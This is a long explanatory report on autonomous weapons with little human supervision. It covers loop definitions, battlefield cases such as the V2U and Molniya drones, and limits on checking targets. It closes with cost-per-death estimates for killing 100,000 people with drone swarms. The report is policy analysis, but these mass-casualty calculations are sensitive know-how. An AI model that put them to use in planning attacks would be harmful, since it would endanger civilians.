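# Mass attacks by autonomous weapons under little human supervision, and how they could escalate into catastrophe

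## What does it mean to reduce human supervision of weapons, and why might it lead to catastrophe?

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon system finds and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have owned a few such weapons for decades, mostly guns that shoot down incoming missiles and munitions that hunt radars. Cheap armed drones have given them a reason to want many more. Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Nearly all of those drones still need a pilot. Engineers are trying to automate the pilot's work, and some researchers fear that this could lead to killing on a very large scale or to a war that nobody intended.

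The most widely used definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". To engage a target is to attack it. The definition depends on who picks the target, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is. A fairly crude device that dives on any radar it detects is therefore autonomous, but a missile that steers itself skilfully is not if an officer chose the ship it is heading towards.

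### In, on and out of the loop

Scholars usually describe supervision by the operator's place in a "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A human is "in the loop" when they approve each attack. For example, the pilot of an ordinary remote-controlled drone flies it over a video link, chooses the target and releases the missile.

With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some warships carry close-in guns that work this way, such as the American Phalanx, which in automatic mode tracks and fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor intervenes. The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons from its special review by senior officials when they defend ships, bases or vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, which are objects, not people.

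With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can call it off after launch. The standard example is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, which Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, defines as a weapon that stays over an area for a long time until targets appear. The Harpy detects radar signals and destroys the radar emitting them. It dates from the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. People still decide where and when to send it, and very few objects emit the signals it targets, which limits the harm it can do.

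The Pentagon's categories correspond only roughly to having a human in or on the loop. Its "semi-autonomous" weapons have a human in the loop and its "operator-supervised" weapons have a human on the loop, but it also counts the supervised weapons as autonomous. The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is also unclear. A weapon can still count as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leaves the weapon to attack its members. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is hard to say whether a person or the software selected those targets.

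The level of human supervision is often a setting that an army can change without buying anything new. Anduril, an American arms company, sells a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company advertises it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still approve each attack. So a force that requires human approval for each attack in peacetime may own weapons that could attack without it, and could drop the requirement during a war.

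Bondar and Mande point to a different gap. Software increasingly merges sensor feeds, assigns tasks and keeps track of hundreds or thousands of drones. If that software also chooses the targets, and each drone attacks only the one it is assigned, then no individual drone or person has selected a target. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to count the commanding software as an autonomous weapon in its own right. This seems the right focus for large attacks, since one program could choose the targets of an entire force.

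### Why armed forces want less supervision

The most immediate reason to reduce human supervision is jamming. A remotely piloted drone depends on a continuous radio link, which an enemy can drown out with electronic noise. Hills, distance and the curvature of the earth can also break the link. Most drones that lose it crash or drift off course. Jamming is much less effective against a drone that can recognise its target and finish the attack without the pilot. In June 2025 Ukraine used a limited version of this in Operation Spiderweb, its raid on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the targets, but the drones could correct their flight and complete the attack after the signal failed.

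People are the next bottleneck. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for each small attack drone: a pilot, someone to watch the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the explosive, and a commander to approve the strike. At that ratio, a thousand drones attacking at once would need three to six thousand people. Ukraine uses up hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and training a good pilot takes far longer than assembling a drone.

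Speed is another reason to reduce human supervision. A missile travelling at the speed of sound covers its last two kilometres in about six seconds, so navies automated their close-in guns long before artificial intelligence in war was a topic of discussion. Military planners now expect the same pressure in attack. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. The new text, which Bloomberg obtained and NDTV reported on in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, includes a warning that the pace of future war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". The concern about adversaries matters as much as the pace of war, because a military that would prefer to keep its human operators may remove them if it expects its opponent to do so.

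A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but US law does not require this. Before the Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy and that the policy did not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, for most autonomous weapons, the approval of senior officials.

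Even this standard is under revision. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that the risks of a hurried rewrite included shorter testing and less room for commanders to exercise judgement. The Pentagon had not released the new text by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. It is moving faster to set up the organisation that would use the weapons. It wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations by October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

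### Two claims about the danger

If every weapon needs an operator, the number of available operators limits the size of an attack. Without operators, a single order, called a mass launch, could release as many weapons as a force has in store, each of which would then find its own target. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares autonomous weapons with rifles in *Robots in war*, an essay for the 2016 World Economic Forum. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, which requires the backing of something close to a whole state. He argues that just a few people could acquire and program a million autonomous weapons. He therefore classes them as potential weapons of mass destruction and expects them to shift power towards terrorists and criminal groups.

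This overstates the case somewhat. Someone still has to build a million weapons, store them, charge them, arm them and bring them within range. Of the three to six people whom Bondar and Mande count behind each drone, autonomy replaces the pilot and perhaps the person at the sensor screen, but not the engineer who handles the explosive. Large launches without pilots also happen already. Cruise missiles need no pilots, and Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, most of them to coordinates that planners had entered beforehand. Autonomy would add the ability to attack targets whose position nobody knew at launch, such as moving vehicles, soldiers in a wood or people in a street. Attacks on those targets have been limited by the need for skilled human attention during the attack, which is harder to increase quickly than the other things they require.

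The other claim is that human operators can use their judgement to question or stop an attack. A pilot may notice that the armoured column on the screen is a line of tractors, or may ask headquarters to confirm a strange order, or refuse it. A large conventional attack needs the cooperation of hundreds or thousands of such people, any of whom can block a criminal or mistaken order. Russell notes that autonomous weapons are well suited to repression for this reason, since bribes and pleas for mercy have no effect on them.

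Jamming makes the problem worse. Armies want autonomy so that a weapon can keep operating when its radio link is lost, but losing the link also blocks any order to come back. The Department of Defense requires its weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. A timer or a geographical boundary can enforce those limits without a radio, but commanders who change their minds cannot call off the attack while the link is down.

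People disagree about how much protection a human operator gives. People who supervise machines often accept the output without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias, and a tired operator with three seconds to object may be almost no safeguard. Soldiers also commit atrocities of their own accord, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Russell replies that Arkin assumes, without saying so, that the machines would be used only on the occasions when soldiers would have fought, which is like assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they once used spears. Both could be right. Arkin's argument concerns typical attacks, and a weapon that kills fewer civilians than soldiers do in those attacks may still make a rare, enormous attack possible.

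### From a warning about speed to a literature on strategy

As early as 2004, the German physicist Jürgen Altmann warned, in an article mainly about military uses of nanotechnology, that autonomous weapons would act and react so fast that two opponents armed with them would feel strong pressure to attack quickly. Sauer credits Altmann with being the first to describe this dynamic.

It reached a wide public only in July 2015, when more than 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics signed an open letter calling for a ban. About 17,000 others also signed, including Stephen Hawking and Noam Chomsky. The signatories compared the weapons' revolutionary potential to that of gunpowder and nuclear arms. Russell's essay, published six months later, contained the argument from numbers and a version of Altmann's argument: autonomous weapons that fight each other must adapt quickly or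 lose, so their behaviour is hard to predict and could cause an accidental war resembling a stock-market "flash crash". Later writers call this a flash war, a conflict in which automated forces react to each other faster than people can intervene.

Security scholars then took up the question. Paul Scharre wrote in 2016 about the operational risks of autonomous weapons, and Michael Horowitz wrote in 2019 about their effect on deterrence. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) drew on the Cold War and on experience with remotely controlled aircraft to argue that the weapons would spread, feed an arms race and make crises more dangerous. They noted that legal and ethical questions had received far more attention than strategic ones. They also described such weapons as "not yet operational", although the Harpy had been around for over twenty years. People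 often disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist because they define them differently.

### Crisis stability and four kinds of escalation

The central term in this literature is crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. Two states whose missiles are safely hidden can wait and talk. If each could destroy the other's forces on the ground within an hour, waiting would be risky even for a government that wants peace. Altmann warned in 2004 that autonomous weapons push rivals towards this second situation, where waiting is risky.

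Escalation is a rise in the scope or violence of a conflict. It can come about in four ways, which differ in what people intended and who had the authority to act:

- Deliberate escalation is a choice. A government that is losing a border battle orders a drone attack on the enemy's capital to raise the stakes.
- Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose effect on the opponent nobody foresaw. A commander destroys some air-defence radars without knowing that the enemy also relies on them to detect nuclear missiles.
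- Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, false alarm or error. Faulty software sends patrol drones across a border, where they attack a barracks.
- Unauthorised escalation starts with someone who had no right to give the order, such as a colonel who launches a drone force against instructions, or an intruder who has stolen the access codes.

A real crisis can combine accidental and deliberate escalation. The attack on the barracks is an accident, but the other government deliberately orders a bombardment in reply, and it may never learn that the first strike was a mistake. An apology is also less believable when several hundred weapons have gone astray than when one has.

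Most of these events would fall far short of what researchers on global risk call a catastrophe. Matthijs Maas and co-authors, who study military AI as a source of such risk, use a threshold of one million deaths across several regions of the world. A drone attack that killed ten thousand people in one city would have more than three times the death toll of 11 September 2001, but only a hundredth of the deaths in that threshold.

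An autonomous attack could in principle reach the threshold directly, if enough weapons were used, or indirectly, by starting or widening a war in which other weapons kill most of the people. The charity adviser Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* emphasises the indirect route. It treats autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" that makes war between great powers, including nuclear war, more likely. On this view, how a frightened government responds to an attack matters more than how many people the drones themselves could kill.

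## How many weapons can one person already launch, and how closely are they watched?

The supply of operators still limits the size of most drone attacks, but armed forces and arms makers are easing that limit in three ways. One person can direct more weapons, software can pick the targets, and a weapon can fly without a link through which someone could recall it. These changes can occur separately, though news reports often call all three "autonomous". A drone that nobody can recall may be heading for a target that a person chose, and one person may send dozens of drones at a single vehicle they have examined carefully.

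In Ukraine, a pilot still usually flies one drone at a time. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame wrote in Salon in September 2026 that nobody has reliable figures for drones with autonomous functions, but that reports suggest they are a small percentage of the millions both sides have used. Usually the pilot picks a target and software steers the drone only for the end of the flight, which is the last 500 metres with one Ukrainian module. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone hit what was probably a Russian tank this way after the drone lost its link to the pilot. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator's guidance, for instance to identify a target, and generally needed some communication with that operator.

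There are exceptions, but the evidence for each comes mostly from the weapon's maker, the army that uses it or the army it attacks, all of which have a stake in the weapon's reputation.

### Drones that flew without a link

The earliest known exception is a Ukrainian test in 2024, which New Scientist revealed in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, told the magazine that ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, set to attack whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him saying there was "no connection to the drone at all", not even video. Operators later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

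Kokhanovskyy sells drones and was speaking at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, so his word is not strong evidence. McAuliffe also points to reports that the quadcopters were preprogrammed, which leaves it unclear whether they selected their own targets. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, unsupervised weapons have killed people, but on a small scale, with ten drones hitting perhaps three targets. Nothing in his quoted remarks suggests that the ten drones shared information, so "salvo" is a safer word than "swarm", which some commentators use. He is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

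There is more physical evidence about Russia's V2U attack drone, because Ukrainian specialists have taken recovered ones apart. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the GUR, found a camera and a small Chinese computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* reported in 2025 that the agency had concluded the V2U can search for and select targets by itself. The GUR also found that an operator could fly the drone by video over a mobile-phone connection, so a person could have been flying it in any given attack by one of those early V2Us.

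Versions of the V2U that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had communications equipment. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, judges from this, the onboard computer and the drones' behaviour at the front that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. "Likely" seems right, because the missing radio shows that nobody was steering, but the drones could have been flying to stored coordinates instead of choosing targets. The evidence that the V2U chooses targets comes largely from Ukrainian intelligence and soldiers, and TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* still found no independent confirmation in July 2026.

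Software like the V2U's can learn to recognise tanks and howitzers fairly easily because they look distinctive. But both armies also travel in civilian vehicles, and Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that a drone would struggle to identify those as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers climb in.

V2Us can also attack as a group without using radio. Each has wings of a different colour, which sets its place in a queue, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article published in The Straits Times in March 2026. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red one's target. Jamming cannot break up this crude swarm, but a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and take its followers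 with it.

The best-documented attack took place on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. A Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that resembles a model aeroplane, was heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators found that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact point to hit, most likely the propane tanks that its developers had trained it to recognise (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times). Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

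The drone had no antenna. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, reports that it was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course, and code that showed which kinds of object it was meant to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. The article does not mention the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Outsiders have confirmed that Russia puts these computers in its drones, but the account of what the software did comes from Ukrainian officials and experts.

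It is doubtful that this was an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense, because a person chose the petrol station and the software chose only the tank. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, a legal commentary (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), argues that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". That is true, but they also selected a place, which restricted the software far more than an order to find propane tanks anywhere in the city would have. The software did not select the three people who died, who were killed because the drone failed to reach its target.

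Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, launching them in waves. Ukraine has run tests too. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said in July that Ukraine had used a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio link to a pilot, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, but had not mass-produced it.

### One operator, several drones

Other developers keep the operator but try to give each one more drones. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than twenty years ago, can already be fired in salvoes that divide up the targets, with the first missile taking the most important, the second taking the next, and so on. Developers are now trying to do the same with cheap drones that communicate with each other in flight.

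Pasika, a system made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, is the most cautious version. The drones navigate to an area on their own and circle there, in radio contact with each other, until the operator orders them to strike targets he or she has identified. One person can keep several weapons ready while still choosing every target, and can withhold the order to strike. A soldier who uses Pasika told the Economist that it has been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for drones flown one at a time.

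Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, automates more of the attack. An operator finds a target with a scout drone, and two bomber drones then attack it automatically. This group of three reportedly had its first success in September 2025, and the company says it has tested groups of up to 25.

The Pentagon has shown something similar with live warheads. In a January 2026 video from a programme called Swarm Forge, one soldier supervised three small drones that attacked three separate targets. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) describes the software, Nemyx, made by the American company Auterion. The operator selects the targets, and the drones divide up the work and replace any that are lost. If they lose all contact with the operator, each continues its task, so the operator may be unable to stop the attack.

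Much bigger attacks do happen. On 13 March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Economist suggested that swarms might have played a role, but nobody has published the number of operators, and several hundred pilots could have flown the drones individually. Some Ukrainian analysts expected mature swarms of even tens of drones to be two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that larger groups use to share data are hard to scale up. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* likewise said in February 2026 that true swarming was not yet dependable in war.

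China has shown the highest number of weapons per operator in any detailed demonstration. *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, presents a system called Atlas. A launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds, and a single operator can control up to 96, the load of two vehicles. In the demonstration, the system picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets on a test range, launched the drones and hit it. An engineer told viewers that the swarm had "autonomously identified" the target. CCTV did not say whether the operator had to approve the strike or could have called it off.

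SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts linked to the state, and that none of it has been independently verified. According to 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong drone swarm*, CCTV has also broadcast a claim that one person can control more than 200 drones, which can keep operating without contact from the operator. In these reports, "control" seems to mean that the operator gives a group its task and software works out what each drone does.

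The Pentagon also wants one person to be able to command a whole fleet. In January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit launched a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would turn a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for many kinds of unmanned vehicle at once (DIU, 2026). Frank Donovan, the general who then led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wanted commanders to state in plain language the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want. He also said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported that the contest had included live testing by November 2026, but that the Pentagon planned to publish results only after the contest finished. There is no public evidence of how many vehicles one person can manage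 with the software, or whether that person would see each target.

| Case | Weapons involved | Who picks the target | Recall after launch | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian test, 2024 | 10 in one launch; operators unknown | Software, according to the maker | None | One manufacturer; others doubt the targeting claim |
| V2U | Attacks in groups; operators unknown | Probably software | None in versions without a radio | Ukrainian intelligence; "likely" according to Bondar |
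| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | About 6 in a group; operators unknown | People chose the station, software the aim point | None | Ukrainian investigators; reporters saw similar drones |
| Pasika | Several per operator | Operator | Operator can withhold the strike order while the link works | Maker and one user |
| Swarmer | 3 per operator in combat, up to 25 in tests | Operator, using the scout | Not reported | Mostly the company |
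| Swarm Forge | 3 per operator | Operator | Drones carry on if the link fails | Pentagon video and the software's maker |
| Atlas | Up to 96 per operator | Software, in the demonstration | Not reported | Chinese state television |
| Orchestrator | No figure published | Not stated | Not stated | Pentagon announcements |

No public source shows one person launching dozens of weapons that each find their own target and cannot be recalled. The highest numbers come from a test range with three targets standing in the open, and the drones without links flew in groups of about six to ten. But the elements exist separately, and a salvo of uncoordinated drones would be easier to assemble than a true swarm because it doesn't need a radio network that survives jamming. The computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost only a few hundred dollars each. A large salvo would be wasteful, since several drones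 may dive on the same truck, but it looks closer than the coordinated swarms in the promotional videos.

### How long would it take to check every target?

One person can launch drones much faster than they can check the targets. At one drone every three seconds, Atlas would release 96 drones in a little under five minutes, or in about two and a half minutes if both vehicles fired together. If each drone had its own target, and a person needed 30 seconds to look at the image, compare it with what else is known and decide, checking all 96 would take that person 48 minutes. The 30 seconds is an assumption, but even at ten seconds each, the checks would take 16 minutes, still much longer than the launch.

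An army could launch drones only as fast as the checker can keep up. One launch every 30 seconds is ten times slower than Atlas can manage. Defenders would then face the drones one or two at a time, so the army would lose much of the advantage of attacking with a swarm.

An army could also share the work among several checkers. The number needed is the time per check divided by the interval between launches, so one vehicle would need ten people and two firing together would need twenty. That is far fewer than 96 pilots, so an army could have a person check every target and still keep most of the labour savings that make swarms attractive. But the checkers would need a working video link to every drone, which jamming could cut.

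The remaining choice is to approve targets in batches. A commander might authorise attacks on every armoured vehicle in a valley. If that decision takes 30 seconds and covers 96 targets, the commander has spent about a third of a second on each and seen none of them. The Pentagon's allowance for a "specific target group" already leaves room for something like this. Batch approval can be reasonable when the valley holds only an enemy tank battalion, but it is riskier if the scene may change before the drones arrive.

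Some attacks require fewer checks or leave more time for them. If all 96 drones are aimed at one command vehicle, as in the Chinese demonstration, a single check covers them. Pasika's drones circle until they get an order, and if the checks were spread over a twenty-minute flight, three people could do them all. Checking is hardest when there are many separate targets and little time, which is also when a mass launch would be most useful. A thousand targets at 30 seconds each would take one person more than eight hours.

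Other software is adding to the targets that people have to check. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which merges sensor data and helps identify targets. With Maven, twenty people in a US Army corps matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand. The United States reportedly used Maven extensively to attack thousands of targets in Iran in a short time. People still make the decisions, but each person has to make far more of them.

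Accounts differ on how long such people spend on each decision. According to early reports, Israeli officers had only seconds to approve each target suggested by Lavender, a program used in Gaza to identify suspected combatants. Kahn and her colleagues think that this was probably wrong and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. That is only partly reassuring, because if the main decision was where to set that level, it was a kind of batch approval, made once and applied to a great many people.

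### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

All this assumes that a person with enough time will notice when the machine is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether pictures of aircraft showed their own side's planes or the enemy's. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with features partly or fully hidden and either ten or seven seconds to answer.

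After most answers, the participants received advice and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right. In a control condition, the participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They probably did so more often when the adviser disagreed with them, because the 23 per cent also includes rounds in which the adviser agreed. They deferred more often in the harder rounds. Among supposedly well-tested advisers, they deferred most to the human, but among those still in training, they deferred more to the AI.

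The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while more knowledge corrects this. If so, a short introductory course could make operators worse at supervising.

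These figures measure deference, which is not always a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 answers out of five right, barely better than chance. Someone who cannot tell the planes apart has good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who cannot check the machine than about trained observers who can. An operator who has a blurred image and a few seconds to look at it may also be unable to check the machine.

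In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, and compared them with the 702 members of the earlier sample who had been to university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed their answers about 40 per cent less often than the civilians. The paper's summary table puts the rates at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, while its main analysis puts them at 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, switching in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. That description made almost no difference to the civilians.

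Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI help people trust machines to the right degree, although they say they cannot prove it. Part of the gap could simply reflect skill, because people who can do a task need less advice. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the young civilians 52 per cent. Either way, the result is mildly encouraging for human supervision. It suggests that choosing and training supervisors well can reduce blind acceptance, although it does not eliminate it. Even in the easier rounds, where they could check the answer against a guide, the civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials.

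People can also make mistakes by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and her co-authors, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Human supervision adds some errors and prevents others, so a fair test of it should count both.

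Neither experiment tested people who supervise weapons for a living, and ten rounds in a survey of about twelve minutes don't reproduce the conditions of a night shift. It may matter more that the adviser in the experiments was often wrong, whereas an army would presumably use targeting software only if it was usually right. Earlier research cited in the West Point paper found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has just approved ninety correct targets may therefore be less likely to notice a bus among the last six than the experiments suggest.

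## Could a single launch kill as many people as a nuclear weapon?

Checking targets slows an attack, but an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible can skip the checks and launch everything at once. For this reason, Russell worries far more about small drones that hunt people than about robot tanks. He said in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* that the problem with full autonomy is that it "creates cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

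### The argument from scale

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell explained that in computing, a service is scalable if a thousand times as much hardware can do a thousand times as much work. Google answers billions of queries a day by adding computers rather than people. Similarly, if nobody has to supervise each attack, a buyer who can use a handful of drones can also use a couple of hundred thousand.

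Russell went further in his evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), saying that launching tens of thousands of small drones, or conceivably millions, would have "the same lethal effect as a hydrogen bomb". He thinks the drones would be much more useful than nuclear weapons because they would leave no radioactive wasteland and an attacker could select victims by ethnicity, gender or age. He also expects them to spread like the Kalashnikov, about 100 million of which are now outside government hands.

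Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person directly kill many people with very little support and no army to command. Guns, tanks and aircraft do not qualify, because the number of people they kill is roughly proportional to the number of people using them.

This definition is unusual. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), by Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant on drones and terrorism, cites a count of 20 definitions in use within the US government alone. Most either list types of weapon, normally nuclear, biological and chemical, or refer to the amount of death and destruction. Kallenborn finds both approaches unsatisfactory because a list doesn't help decide whether to add a new weapon, and a definition based only on effects would include the airliners hijacked on 11 September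 2001.

The label "weapon of mass destruction" has consequences. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, bans placing such weapons in orbit but doesn't define them. The public also seems to treat them differently from other weapons. In a 2012 poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 per cent of Americans wanted their country to intervene militarily in Syria, but 63 per cent would have supported intervention if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

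Kallenborn concludes that armed drone swarms that choose their own targets count as weapons of mass destruction. They could kill large numbers of people, and current software cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. He excludes swarms whose targets a person selects. He is more cautious than Russell about the number of deaths. In a 2021 article, he wrote that swarms were unlikely to match most nuclear weapons but could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He put that harm at tens of thousands of deaths. In his talk *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, he compared swarms mainly to chemical and non-contagious biological weapons, and only "potentially" to low-yield nuclear ones.

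He cites estimates of 39,000 to 80,000 deaths at Nagasaki and roughly 90,000 to 146,000 at Hiroshima in 1945, including soldiers. A toll of 100,000 is therefore a fair benchmark for a small nuclear weapon, though a single modern weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people. No drone attack has killed anywhere near 100,000 people. Kallenborn acknowledged in 2020 that there were no examples from which to judge how much harm a true swarm could do.

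### Reworking the cost estimate

In 2020, Aguirre estimated that killing 100,000 people with small lethal drones would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. He assumed that each drone could cost as little as $100. If half the drones killed someone, each death would take two drones, or $200, which he doubled to $400 to cover delivery. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke repeat his calculation in their chapter on military AI and global catastrophe.

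The calculation is a simple product:

cost per death = price per drone × drones used per death × delivery factor

Aguirre's values are $100, 2 and 2. The war in Ukraine now provides some evidence about the price and the number of drones per death, but not about the cost of delivering a mass launch.

The relevant price is that of the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small drone that a pilot steers through video goggles. Schneier's *The Future of Drone Warfare* quotes a report in which the head of a Ukrainian drone school gave a price of up to $400. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a more recent essay that defends Russell's side of the argument, uses $500. Factories already make these drones by the million, so mass production has not by itself brought the price down to $100. The $500 also leaves out most of the cost of autonomy. The computers in the drones Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia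 cost a few hundred dollars each.

A drone that only has to kill unprotected people might be cheaper than one that can also damage vehicles. Russell told the Lords that he imagined a price as low as that of a landmine, about £6, but this was a guess about the future.

Success is harder to measure. *Drone WMDs* estimates that 75 per cent of drones never reach their targets, so on average four are needed for each one that arrives. A drone that arrives may still kill no one, because it may hit an empty dugout, damage a truck, or wound someone who survives.

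National totals give a rough idea of how many drones each death takes. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, expects his country to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). That is 22,000 to 25,000 a day. Ukraine's official count of Russian soldiers killed and wounded rose by 12,000 between 15 and 21 November, or roughly 2,000 a day. If drones cause 80 per cent of those casualties, as *Drone WMDs* states, Ukraine makes about 15 FPV drones for every Russian soldier that drones kill or wound. If one in three of these casualties dies, that is about 45 drones for each death.

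This ratio is crude because Ukraine has an interest in reporting high Russian losses, some of its drones are still in storage, many are aimed at vehicles or supplies, and the share of casualties who die is an assumption. But the ratio is so far from Aguirre's two drones per death that correcting these errors would probably not close the gap.

Every row keeps Aguirre's doubling for delivery. The first four also keep his assumption, built into the 50 per cent, that each drone that gets through kills one person. The 10 per cent in the fourth row is an analyst's rule of thumb for long-range drones attacking Russia.

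| Assumptions | Price per drone | Drones per death | Cost per death | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Cost of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, 2020 | $100 | 2 | $400 | 200,000 | $40 million |
| Ukrainian price | $500 | 2 | $2,000 | 200,000 | $200 million |
| Ukrainian price, 25% arrive | $500 | 4 | $4,000 | 400,000 | $400 million |
| Ukrainian price, 10% arrive | $500 | 10 | $10,000 | 1 million | $1 billion |
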